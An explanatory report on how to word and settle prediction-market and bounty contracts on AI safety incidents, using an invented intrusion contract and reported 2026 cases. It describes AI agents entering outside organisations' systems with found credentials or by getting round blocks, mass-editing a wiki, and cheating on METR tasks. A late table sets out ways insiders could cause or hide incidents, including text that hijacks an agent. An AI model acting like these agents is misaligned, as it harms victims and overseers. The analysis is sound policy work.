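# Settling Disputed Outcomes of Forecasting and Bounty Contracts on AI Safety Events

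## What the contracts are and how settlement can fail

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. A bounty contract pays whoever first shows a specified kind of flaw in a specified system. Both have uses in AI safety. A company that relies on an AI developer's products can offset part of its potential loss by buying event contracts that pay out if one of the developer's systems breaks into someone else's network. A developer, or an outside body that wants to test the developer's claims, can offer a bounty to researchers who make a model misbehave.

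A forecasting or bounty contract pays out in two steps. First, the resolver, which can be a person, body or procedure, decides what happened under the contract's terms. This decision is the resolution, and the payment that follows is the settlement. Few such contracts on AI have carried large sums, so most of the evidence on how these steps go wrong comes from other prediction markets, credit derivatives, cyber insurance, and the rewards that software firms pay for security bugs.

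### Who pays whom, and what the price means

The sample contract, an invented example, pays $1 if an AI agent run by a named developer gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers during the event window, 1 January to 31 March 2027. An AI agent is a model that can carry out commands as well as produce text. Buyers pay 20 cents each for one million contracts.

| Outcome | Buyers, who paid $200,000 | Sellers, who received $200,000 |
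|---|---|---|
| The event happens | Collect $1,000,000 and gain $800,000 | Pay $1,000,000 and lose $800,000 |
| The event does not happen | Collect nothing and lose $200,000 | Pay nothing and gain $200,000 |

A buyer breaks even on average if the event has one chance in five. Anyone who thinks it is more likely than that has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to sell. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore describes the price as the market's estimate of the event's probability, at least when traders can't control the event.

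*Design and Performance Aspects of Information Security Prediction Markets for Risk Management* (Pandey and Snekkenes, 2015) derives the market price from traders' beliefs. Trader *i* puts the probability at *Pᵢ*, which equals the true probability *T* plus an error *Eᵢ*. Each trader wants a holding proportional to *Pᵢ − M*, where *M* is the market price. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so the holdings must sum to zero. *M* must therefore equal the average of all the *Pᵢ*, which is *T* plus the average error. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel as more traders join.

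Traders' errors may not be independent when a contract concerns an AI safety event. When only the developer can see what its agents did, a thousand outside traders may rely on the same few press reports and make the same mistake, which averaging their estimates does not remove.

The price also reflects the chance that the contract pays, which can differ from the chance that the event happens. A buyer might put the risk of an intrusion at 30%, the chance that a real intrusion comes to light in time and satisfies the resolver at 60%, and the chance that the sellers pay if they lose at 95%. Leaving aside the chance of a mistaken payout, the contract is worth 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 17 cents, to her. She will refuse it at 20 cents even though she thinks the event is much more likely than that price implies. Pandey and Snekkenes expect buyers and sellers to build this cost of trust into their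 offers, and warn that too little trust may prevent any trade.

A bounty contract has no market price and no trader on the other side. Patrick Levermore's 2023 report on AI safety bounties for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes a description of the usual process from HackerOne, a company that hosts software bounty programmes. A firm running a bounty sets a budget and a scope, meaning which systems outsiders may test and how. A researcher who finds a bug reports its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The firm's developers confirm the bug, and the firm pays. The researcher risks her time, and the firm itself decides whether it owes her the money.

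### Three ways to fail

Suppose that on 14 February one of the developer's agents gets into a supplier's server during a coding task. The supplier doesn't notice. The developer's engineers see the intrusion in their logs, fix the vulnerability and tell nobody. On 31 March there is no public evidence, so the resolver finds that the event did not happen, and the buyers lose $200,000 on a contract they should have won.

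In a similar case in 2006, the betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left the country's airspace by 31 July. The contract clearly named the US Department of Defense as the settlement source, the body whose statement counts as evidence of the outcome. According to Pandey and Snekkenes, North Korea claimed such a test in early July and news outlets reported it, but the Department did not confirm it and the contract settled at zero. They add that a different source might have reversed the result, while several sources might have led to a dispute between the traders and the operator. An AI developer would be an even worse source because it has its own reasons to stay silent about its agents.

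Now suppose everyone has the logs, which show that the agent entered the supplier's server with a password an employee had left on a public web page. The buyers call this unauthorised access. The sellers reply that nobody had forbidden the agent to use the password, and the supplier, which wants to keep the developer as a customer, says it does not mind. More facts will not settle the dispute, because the parties disagree about what "unauthorised access" covers.

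Software security has long had such disputes. Eduardo Vela, a security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat, wrote in 2016 from the vendor's side of bug bounty programmes that people often find it hard to decide objectively what is a bug. His example was a flaw in glibc, a basic software library. He considered it clearly exploitable for most users, but acknowledged that others might find the conditions for an attack ridiculous.

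The third failure is nonpayment after a correct ruling. The sellers of the sample contract owe $1 million. If they don't have the $800,000 beyond what the buyers paid them, they can't pay in full. Sellers may also have the money and refuse to pay. The *CFTC/SEC Investor Alert* on binary options, issued by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, describes customer complaints that internet trading platforms cancelled withdrawal requests, refused to credit accounts or ignored calls and emails. Binary options have the same all-or-nothing payoff as event contracts. Because the complaints allege fraud by retail platforms, they show that refusal happens but not how often honest markets fail to pay.

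These failures need different remedies. When logs are hidden, settlement requires either an investigator with access to them or a rule for what happens if no evidence appears. Better drafting before the trade can prevent disputes over wording, and a reader whom both sides accept can settle them afterward. When the party who owes money can't pay, only money set aside in advance will help. In practice, the failures also make each other more likely. For example, a seller who is short of cash has a strong incentive to dispute the wording.

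### Why AI safety events are hard to settle

The developer typically runs the agent and holds the fullest record of what it did. A victim may have logs too, but may not be able to tell from them whether the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was. Some definitions also depend on what the developer intended. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a 2026 question on a website where people bet play money, covers systems that operate in ways their developers did not intend and excludes those that operated as designed, however harmful the result. An outsider would need design documents as well as logs to tell the two apart.

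"Incident" and "breach" also have no agreed threshold. That question requires more than $100 million in damage directly attributable to the AI system. A second question, Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, applies only to companies worth over $10 billion and requires more than $1 billion in damage, a bankruptcy, or a fall of at least half in the company's market value. Under its terms, how closely the agent followed its instructions does not matter, provided that nobody meant harm. A $200 million loss at a large company could count under the first question but not the second. If the intrusion in the sample contract cost the victim nothing, it would count under neither.

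Even the carefully written second question had to be amended. A user asked what would happen if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, introduced a bug that cost $1 billion. The creator then added that buggy code counts if the agent deploys it by itself, but not if a human approves it. A term added after trading has begun is a clarification, and it moves value between people who have already bet. This one narrowed the event, which hurts anyone holding yes.

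Proof can also be dangerous. A transcript in which a model gives working instructions for making a virus proves the flaw, but anyone who reads it also gets the instructions. Pandey and Snekkenes address the equivalent problem in software by delaying settlement and publication. The contract expires on its stated date but is settled only after someone has tested the flaw and told the vendor. The market operator can give the vendor a fixed period to release a repair, then settle the contract and publish some or all of the details, whether or not the repair exists. This method suits AI models poorly, since Levermore expects their flaws to be harder to fix quickly than software bugs, and the fixed period may well end before the flaw is fixed.

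Delay also makes payment less certain, because the losing side has more time to run out of money. The developer itself would be a risky seller. Pandey and Snekkenes expect software vendors to trade contracts on their own products to signal quality. An AI developer that did the same would owe the most just after a breach, when customers were leaving and lawsuits were arriving.

### From software flaws to AI models

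The practice of paying for evidence of flaws developed in software security, where companies began by buying the information outright. Dark Reading's *More Exploits For Sale Means Better Security* dates the first such programme to 2002, when the security firm iDefense launched its Vulnerability Contributor Program. TippingPoint's Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. Kannan and Telang's *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* contrasts iDefense, which paid finders and shared the information with its own clients, with the older practice of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which took reports from volunteers, verified them and published warnings for all users.

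In *Vulnerability markets* (2005), a talk at a hackers' conference, Böhme complained that the market for information about security vulnerabilities was neither structured nor liquid, and discussed several alternatives. One was the "remote root derivative", which he presented as part of a hypothetical world. It was a financial contract on whether someone would find a way to take full control of a system remotely. Such instruments came to be called exploit derivatives, and they are effectively event contracts.

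Vela explains the contracts with a small example. Carlos maintains websites for a hundred clients and loses working time whenever a flaw forces an update. He pays $10 to Mallory, a researcher who has studied one of his plug-ins, and she agrees to pay him $100 if anyone finds a bug in it within a year. Eve knows the code better and offers the same protection for $5. Mallory buys it and keeps the other $5 whether or not anyone finds a bug, since Eve's $100 would cover her debt to Carlos. The market's estimate of the chance that someone finds a bug has moved from 10% towards 5%. But Mallory's trade with Eve also makes Carlos's payment depend on Eve, whom he has never met, because Mallory must find the $100 herself if Eve defaults.

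Unlike insurance, such a contract pays without proof that the holder suffered a loss, which removes one common subject of dispute. It also rewards discovery, because a researcher who finds a bug can buy contracts before reporting it. In Pandey and Snekkenes's model, if the price starts at 40 cents, buying *n* contracts costs her an average of 0.40 + *n/L* dollars each, where *L* measures how easily the market absorbs large orders. If she is certain of her bug, she makes the most profit, 0.09*L* dollars, by buying 0.3*L* contracts. That is $90 when *L* is 1,000 and $90,000 when *L* is one million, so a thin market gives her almost no reason to look for bugs.

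Someone still has to rule on the bug. Vela suggested spreading the risk over several referees, or replacing them where possible with a prepared machine that holds a hidden marker, so that an attacker who retrieves the marker has proved the flaw. He argued that the more discretion a referee has, the higher the fee must be to keep bribes unattractive. Pandey and Snekkenes instead gave nearly every task to one clearing house, a body that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. It would test reported flaws, keep them secret, inform the vendor, make the final decision and guarantee payment. Combining these jobs is convenient, but they can conflict. If the losing party is insolvent, the clearing house must cover the payment, so it saves money by ruling in that party's favour. Pandey and Snekkenes argued for their design but did not test it on a working market.

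The law was another obstacle. Schwalb argued in *Exploit Derivatives & National Security* that even a pilot market would need a statutory safe harbour. According to Vela, he worried that vendors could use copyright, trade secret and critical infrastructure law to keep flaws permanently hidden from the public. Vela replied that many vendors had since begun to reward disclosure. That is only partly reassuring for AI, because Levermore warns that AI companies may require bounty hunters to keep their findings private, in which case a bounty would hide examples that researchers would otherwise have published.

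The January 2026 slides *decentralized finance a market mechanism for cybersecurity risk insurance* report that insurance against hacks of blockchain-based financial services has failed to win substantial adoption. They also object that fully automated decisions about losses cannot handle ambiguous hacks. Insurance in this unusual industry differs from forecasting and bounty contracts, but it has the same wording problem.

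Proposals for AI followed the bounty side of this history. Brundage and colleagues argued for "bias and safety bounties" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), one of the works on which Levermore drew. He recommended trials in three formats:

- An independent organisation or a government defines a dangerous capability in advance and pays up to $1 million to anyone who draws it out of a public model.
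- A panel of experts, convened by the developer, judges open submissions for prizes of up to $10,000.
- Trusted researchers test a private system by invitation, for up to $100,000.

The largest prizes go with the format that leaves least to the developer's judgement. These figures are suggestions, and actual programmes have paid less.

### What exists today

Some of the public event contracts on AI safety are very small. In spring 2026 traders on Manifold put the $100 million loss-of-control incident at 25% and the damage to a major company at 21%. The largest amount on either page was about 3,000 units of play money, three times what the site offers a newcomer to start trading. The second question sets a dollar threshold ten times as high, yet traders gave it nearly the same probability. The different exclusions may explain that, or there may be too few traders to correct it. The second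 question's creator has promised not to trade and will resolve it at their discretion, on evidence that users post in the comments before the close. That may be adequate for play money, but it is little evidence of how people would behave with $800,000 at stake.

Early bounties offered real but modest rewards. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for OpenAI's services, or $10,000 in all. By that year, each of the 22 most successful hackers on HackerOne had earned over $1 million in total. An internal OpenAI panel chose the contest's winners by criteria such as novelty and help in understanding risks. One researcher told Levermore that no entry had given OpenAI's staff a valuable update, and mainly blamed the contest's design. OpenAI had not released the entries when Levermore wrote, so outsiders could not check the panel's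 choices.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a standing bug bounty programme with the bounty platform Bugcrowd, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. It covers, among other things, attacks in which outside text hijacks an AI agent. Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* advises researchers to include steps to reproduce the problem and to explain what harm could plausibly follow. Another tester can repeat the steps, but whether the harm is plausible enough to earn a reward is a matter of opinion. The researcher has to disclose the flaw before she learns whether she will be paid.

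## Writing terms that can be settled

The sample contract is a single sentence that leaves eight questions open: which acts count, who must have carried them out, how much harm they must do, when they must happen, how long the evidence may take to appear, whose statements count as evidence, how strong the proof must be, and what the contract pays if proof never comes. Drafters can use these questions as a checklist for any event contract on AI safety. They can test their answers against four groups of intrusions that came to light between July and September 2026.

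In July, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June, another OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test. Anthropic's models also breached three organisations, in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). None of the developers meant its agents to attack these victims.

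### Which acts count

"Unauthorised access" can mean entry that the owner of a computer did not permit, or entry that defeats a technical barrier. The first reading is closer to what worries a buyer, and the second is easier to check in logs. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system. In the other two cases, it used credentials it had found in a public repository. Guessing the password meets both readings, but using the found credentials clearly meets only the first, as would using a password left on a public web page.

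OpenAI disclosed a similar episode in its technical report of August 2026. On 26 May, its agents found six publicly exposed Hugging Face user tokens, which work like passwords, and used them to create a repository on the site. The company found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. This episode alone could decide who gets $1 million on a contract covering April to June.

Drafters could set a higher bar by making contracts pay only for compromises of a whole platform. OpenAI (2026), in its first post on the attack, distinguished these from the use of exposed credentials on single accounts. This would spare the resolver many trivial cases, but a buyer whose own cloud account was broken into would get nothing.

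A workable definition describes the means of entry. The agent must use a credential that nobody issued to it or its operator, or get around a technical control, and the victim must not have given permission beforehand. A supplier's later decision that it does not mind would not change the outcome. The Medicare case meets this definition. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent met blocks and then found a way around them. The agent's visits to three other Australian public bodies' websites do not meet the definition, because the deputy prime minister described them as normal use of public information.

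The definition leaves out some worrying behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that researchers found on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that the episode was its agents' work. If the wiki let anyone edit, the agents needed no credential and defeated no control. Buyers worried about that kind of event need a contract that covers a different act.

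The terms should also not depend on the model's motive. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's account that Gemini stopped each time it became clear that the systems were real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after reasoning that the systems might be real, and OpenAI's model treated its target as part of the simulation. A Google spokesperson said that Gemini had "acted appropriately". If the contract required misaligned behaviour, sellers would cite her statement to argue that the condition had not been met.

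### Whose agent and whose computers

Read literally, the sample contract would not cover the Gemini entries, because it requires an agent "run by" the named developer, and an outside security firm, Irregular, was running the test. Sabin reports that the same firm's tests led to incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Drafters can tie the contract to the model's developer or to whoever operates the model. If it covers any use of the developer's model, it includes use by every customer and criminal, so a Yes may be close to certain for a popular model. If it covers the developer only when it operates the model itself, the price better reflects the developer's own precautions, but the developer can move its riskiest tests outside the contract by hiring a contractor. A sensible compromise is to cover the developer and anyone who tests or trains the model on its behalf.

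Contract terms should cover all of a developer's models, released or not, because a contract that names a single model is more likely to be disputed. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release both took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model. A contract on GPT-5.6 Sol would have led to an argument about how large its share had to be for the attack to count.

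The contract should also define the victim. During the July attack, agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The customer was the victim, but Modal owned the machines, so a contract limited to an organisation's own computers could exclude this case. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, but the words "another organisation's" rightly exclude that break-in.

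### How much harm

A dollar threshold suits a buyer who wants to offset their own loss. It also excludes small incidents, but the resolver may have to wait for accounts, insurance claims and lawsuits before applying it. A contract with no threshold settles sooner and gives earlier warning, but it pays for events that some people will call harmless.

Several of the 2026 cases are of that kind. Anews reports that Google told the *Wall Street Journal* the Gemini entries did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied that the models were carrying out real attacks. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Neither case would come near the $100 million that one of the Manifold questions requires. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei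 and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm, which would include both.

A technical threshold lies between these two choices. It requires that the agent read non-public data, changed something or ran commands. The Medicare case meets it because the agent reached non-public files, but the Gemini case may not. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, relays reports that the model retrieved no information from the systems it entered. Adding this threshold to the sample contract could therefore change a Yes to a No even when nobody disputes the facts. Since the contract is about access, the simplest fix is to state that access alone is enough.

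Thresholds that a developer wrote for its own use may be too imprecise to settle a bet. OpenAI's safety policy reserves the label "critical" for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Hugging Face attack met this standard on one expert's plain reading, but that the policy's wording left room for dispute. For example, the policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels".

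Numbers can be ambiguous as well. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model tries a task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, gets the answer by cheating twice and fails four times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If the evaluator discards the two cheating attempts, the rate is four out of eight, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%. Depending on the scoring rule, the same ten attempts can put the task beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or within it. For a contract that pays if METR reports a horizon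 above 48 hours, one figure would lead to No and two would lead to Yes, so the terms must name the scoring rule along with the source and the number.

### The event window and the reporting period

An intrusion may last for days, so the terms should date it by the first successful access. Otherwise, one attack could count in two quarters. Published dates can be vague. Press reports place the Gemini entries in May without giving the day, which is enough for a contract on the second quarter but not for one whose window closed on 15 May.

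Time zones matter when an announcement comes close to a deadline. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese announced the breach in New York on a Wednesday, when it was already Thursday in Australia. SBS News' early report, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), went out at 21:14 UTC on 23 September. If a contract accepted evidence until the end of 23 September, that report would have counted by New York time but not by Sydney time.

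Polymarket, a large prediction market, has had the same problem. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, describes a contract on whether a commercial airline would have another evacuation before March. The settlement source, the US aviation regulator, dates incidents by local time, so settling the contract as No was premature until 5 a.m. Eastern Time on 1 March, when February ended in Hawaii. Naming one time zone in the terms avoids this problem.

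Far more money depends on the reporting period, as the 2026 incidents show.

| Incident | Date of event | First public disclosure | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's announcement, reported by Anadolu Agency | 91 to 120 days after the first breach |
| Gemini's entry into three companies | May | Confirmed 18 September | Google, after a *Wall Street Journal* report; Sabin | 110 to 140 days |
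| Medicare portal access | 18 June | 23 September, New York time | Australia's prime minister; SBS News | 97 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days, and 10 to name the developer |

A contract on whether an agent from any of these developers would gain unauthorised access in the second quarter of 2026 would have paid No if it required public confirmation by 30 June. Three of the four incidents had happened by then, but the earliest disclosure was still a month away. The loss-of-control question on Manifold has the same defect. The incident must happen in 2026 and be publicly documented by 31 December 2026, so an intrusion in November would have to be documented within weeks.

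A 60-day reporting period, ending on 29 August, would have covered only Anthropic's breaches. A 90-day period would have covered all three, the last with five days to spare. But 90 days would have been too short if Gemini's entries had happened at the end of June and taken as long to emerge. The table includes only disclosed incidents, so it probably understates the usual delay.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives dates for each stage of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI found the breach 54 days after it happened, during a review of its models' activity. The company took another 30 days to email a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The public learned of the breach 13 days later. Google's delay was partly a choice, since Irregular says it notified the developers in late July and Google disclosed nothing until a newspaper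 asked in September.

A longer reporting period ties up money. If the sample contract's full $1 million sits on deposit and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, six more months cost $20,000, or 2 cents a contract, which is a tenth of the price. The terms can limit this cost by allowing a Yes to settle early, while a No waits for the end of the period.

### Whether it happens, and when

The choice of dates also changes what a price means. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied Polymarket trades up to September 2026, including questions offered with several deadlines. One week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, while one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Anyone who looked only at the first price would have concluded that traders thought a strike unlikely, when they expected one by the end of the year.

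Such a set of contracts is a deadline ladder. Let *F(d)* be the probability that the event happens by date *d*, π the probability that it happens by the last deadline, and *G(d)* the probability that it happens by *d* if it happens at all. Then

*F(d) = π × G(d)*.

The Iran prices give π = 0.75 and *G* = 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27, for 28 February. A forecast's logarithmic score also splits into a part for whether the event happens and a part for when, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If 28 February had been the first deadline on the ladder, these prices would have scored log₂ 0.20, or about −2.3 bits, after the strike. Doubt about whether a strike would happen accounts for −0.4 bits of this, and doubt about its date accounts for −1.9.

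Fan and colleagues applied this split to 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. They measured what prices added about whether an event would happen by comparing them with the base rate for similar ladders. For timing, they compared prices with a baseline that kept the market's overall probability but spread it evenly over the remaining days. Prices added 0.25 bits of information per ladder per day about whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, with a margin of error on the timing figure that includes zero. Only about one eighth of the information therefore concerned timing. One day before the first public report, contracts were priced at 50 cents or more for 56% of the unscheduled events, compared with all 51 central bank decisions used for comparison.

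These results come from one platform and mostly concern wars and diplomacy, so the one-eighth figure may not hold for AI. The study also dates each event by the first public report that meets the contract's rule. That works for an air strike, which the press may report within hours. An intrusion by an AI agent can stay hidden for months, so its contract combines the other two questions with a third, when the public will find out.

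Contracts with different reporting deadlines could price that question separately. Suppose three contracts cover the same event window, January to March 2027, and differ only in the date by which evidence must appear. If they trade at 12 cents for 30 June, 17 cents for 30 September and 20 cents for 31 December, traders expect 60% of the intrusions that come to light by the end of the year to do so by the end of June, and 85% by the end of September. A buyer who cares about whether an intrusion happened should choose the latest deadline she can accept.

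### Whose statements count

Naming a single settlement source keeps a contract short, but that source's silence can then decide the outcome, as it did with the North Korean missile test. If a contract accepts only the developer's word, the developer can choose the quarter in which the contract pays by timing its confirmation. The developers in the cases above eventually confirmed their part, but press reports forced some of the confirmations. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents.

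A contract that names several sources should rank them separately for each fact. The victim knows what it permitted, and the developer has the best records of whose agent it was. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion run from end to end by an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified the model five days later, so the resolver needed both statements. An admission also deserves more weight than a denial, because it usually goes against the speaker's interests.

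A contract can rank independent investigators above both parties, but only on what they examined. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the tokens used in May.

Many contracts fall back on "a consensus of credible reporting", a phrase that Polymarket Guide shows traders and voters can apply loosely. Contracts on the 2025 Detroit Grand Prix and on the Democratic primary for mayor of New York both allowed settlement on that basis. Polymarket's dispute voters insisted on the official result for the Grand Prix, but the primary contract settled on press reports without a challenge. Counting outlets does not help much either. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Anews, Kerns and Sabin all drew on the same *Wall Street Journal* story. Good terms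 therefore require reports from two news organisations with separate sources.

Government reports are hard to use for settling contracts because the law keeps most of them secret. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office is to publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so nobody could use it to confirm what a named developer's agent did. An intrusion in early 2027 might not appear in a summary until 2028. Most of the statute's definition of a critical safety incident also requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an ordinary break-in may never be reported.

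The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and places those reports under confidentiality rules. A code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code covers security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident doesn't clearly fit either category. These rules also depend on the developer to notice the incident and classify it correctly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places external reporting after detection, triage and investigation.

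Public incident databases repeat evidence that is already public. For example, the OECD's monitor lists *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an AI incident. The entry draws on press articles, and the reasoning for its classification is labelled as AI-generated. The OECD's definition of an incident also differs from the sample contract's, which requires an agent to enter another organisation's computers. An agent that deletes its own user's files has not done so. A resolver can use such a database to find evidence but should not rely on it to decide the outcome.

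The terms should also allow for corrections. Polymarket Guide describes an earthquake contract that waits 24 hours after a qualifying tremor in case the US Geological Survey revises the magnitude. Contracts on AI incidents need a longer wait. OpenAI added substantial details to its account of the Hugging Face attack a week after first publishing it, and more in late August. Waiting 30 days before paying a Yes would catch the early revisions without holding the money until every investigation has ended.

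### How strong the proof must be

The Manifold question about damage to a major company requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than false. This standard suits an event contract because both possible mistakes cost the same, with a wrong Yes taking $1 from a seller and a wrong No taking $1 from a buyer. If the resolver puts the probability of the event at *q*, ruling Yes sends an average of 1 − *q* dollars to the wrong side, and ruling No sends an average of *q* dollars. So Yes is the better ruling whenever *q* is above one half.

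A stricter standard, such as 90%, protects better against forged logs and rumours, but it also favours sellers, particularly if the developer refuses to release its records. The choice would rarely have mattered in the 2026 cases. On 16 July the public evidence did not identify OpenAI under either standard, and on 21 July OpenAI's own statement met both. The choice will matter when a developer denies that the agent was its own.

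Drafters should also state whether the standard of proof applies to each element or to the whole event. Suppose the resolver is 70% sure that the access was unauthorised and, independently, 70% sure that the agent belonged to the developer. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the buyers win if it applies to each element and lose if it applies to the whole event. Applying it to the whole event is consistent with the argument about the cost of mistakes.

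### If the evidence never comes

Contracts usually pay No if nobody proves the event in time. Polymarket applies this rule strictly in its contracts on executive orders. If an order does not appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day, the result is No even if the president signed it. The rule takes little work to apply, and everyone knows in advance when the contract will end. But sellers profit from secrecy, and the price becomes a forecast of disclosed intrusions rather than all intrusions.

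Terms that refund buyers whenever an intrusion is neither proved nor disproved can destroy the market, even though they seem fairer to buyers. Outsiders can seldom prove that no intrusion took place, so almost every quiet quarter would end in a refund. The sellers of the sample contract would lose $800,000 on a Yes and earn nothing otherwise, so nobody would sell. A refund can work only in a narrower case, such as when a specific, credible accusation remains unresolved at the deadline. Even then, the terms must state which price to return, because contracts may have changed hands at many prices.

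Part payment follows the resolver's doubts more closely. If he thinks an unresolved accusation is 40% likely to be true, each contract pays 40 cents. On one million contracts, buyers would receive $400,000, compared with $200,000 under a refund at the original price and nothing under No. If the resolver is well calibrated, neither side gains on average from the missing evidence. But each percentage point is worth $10,000, so both sides have a reason to dispute every estimate. This means part payment requires more trust in the resolver than the other rules do, so No is the better default for a contract sold to strangers, provided the reporting period is long and the contract's title refers to *disclosed* access.

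### The sample contract, clause by clause

The rewritten contract still pays $1 and keeps its event window.

| Question | Original term | Rewritten term |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Gains unauthorised access | An agent enters a system or account with a credential that nobody issued to it or its operator, or by getting round a technical control. Permission counts only if the victim gave it beforehand. Motive is irrelevant. |
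| Agent and victim | An AI agent run by a named developer; another organisation's computers | The agent uses any model made by the developer, released or not. The developer, or someone testing or training the model on its behalf, is operating it. The victim is any other organisation, and its accounts and rented machines count as its computers. |
| Harm | None stated | Access is enough. |
| Event window | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | The first successful access falls between 00:00 UTC on 1 January and 24:00 UTC on 31 March 2027. If only a range of dates is public, more than half of it must fall in the window. |
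| Reporting period | None stated | Evidence must be public by 24:00 UTC on 30 September 2027. A Yes can settle 30 days after the first sufficient evidence appears. A No waits until the period ends. |
| Settlement sources | None stated | First, findings by a court, a government agency or an independent investigator with access to the logs. Next, the victim's statements on permission and entry, and the developer's on whose agent it was. Last, original reports by two news organisations with separate sources. |
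| Standard of proof | None stated | The event as a whole is more likely than not to have happened. |
| No sufficient evidence | None stated | The contract pays nothing. |

If these terms were moved back nine months, they would cover April to June 2026 and accept evidence until the end of that year. Contracts naming Google, Anthropic or OpenAI would all pay. The OpenAI contract would pay even without the Medicare breach, because its agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in May already meets the definition. OpenAI published that episode on 26 August, so the contract could have settled on 25 September. Someone willing to sell a contract on the original sentence at 20 cents should ask considerably more for one on these terms.

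## Insiders, manipulation and legal limits on listing

The sample contract's rewritten terms are easier to settle than the original sentence, but they are also easier to exploit because they disregard harm and motive. One engineer can loosen an agent's restrictions, and one manager can hold back an incident report until October. Either could trade on information that the rest of the market lacks (insider trading). The contract also creates moral hazard, because anyone who profits from an intrusion has less reason to prevent it.

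### Ways to profit from control

Buyers of the contract hold Yes, and sellers hold No.

| Method | Developer's staff | Outside evaluators | Bug finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause the event, holding Yes | Give an agent wider network access than its task needs | Connect a security test to a real company's systems | Publish text that hijacks an agent and sends it into another network |
| Hide the event, holding No | Leave the intrusion out of an incident report | Word the findings so narrowly that they omit it | Keep a discovered intrusion quiet |
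| Time the disclosure, holding either | Pick the date of the announcement | Deliver the report before or after the deadline | Publish before or after the deadline |
| Trade on an unreported flaw, usually holding Yes | Buy after learning that a safeguard does not work | Buy after watching the model escape in a private test | Buy after finding a way to hijack the agent |

Staff have the most opportunities to manipulate outcomes, but evaluators are easier to overlook. Several of the 2026 intrusions happened because tests were misconfigured, apparently by accident. A contractor with a Yes position could misconfigure a test deliberately, and the logs might look no different. The resulting intrusion would still count under the rewritten terms.

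What a contract pays for affects whether bug finders gain by reporting flaws. Exploit derivatives reward a researcher for reporting her bug, but the sample contract pays only if an agent actually breaks in. A researcher who has found a way to hijack the agent and bought Yes still needs somebody to use the flaw before she gets paid. She therefore has a financial reason to leave it open, and a stronger one to use it herself.

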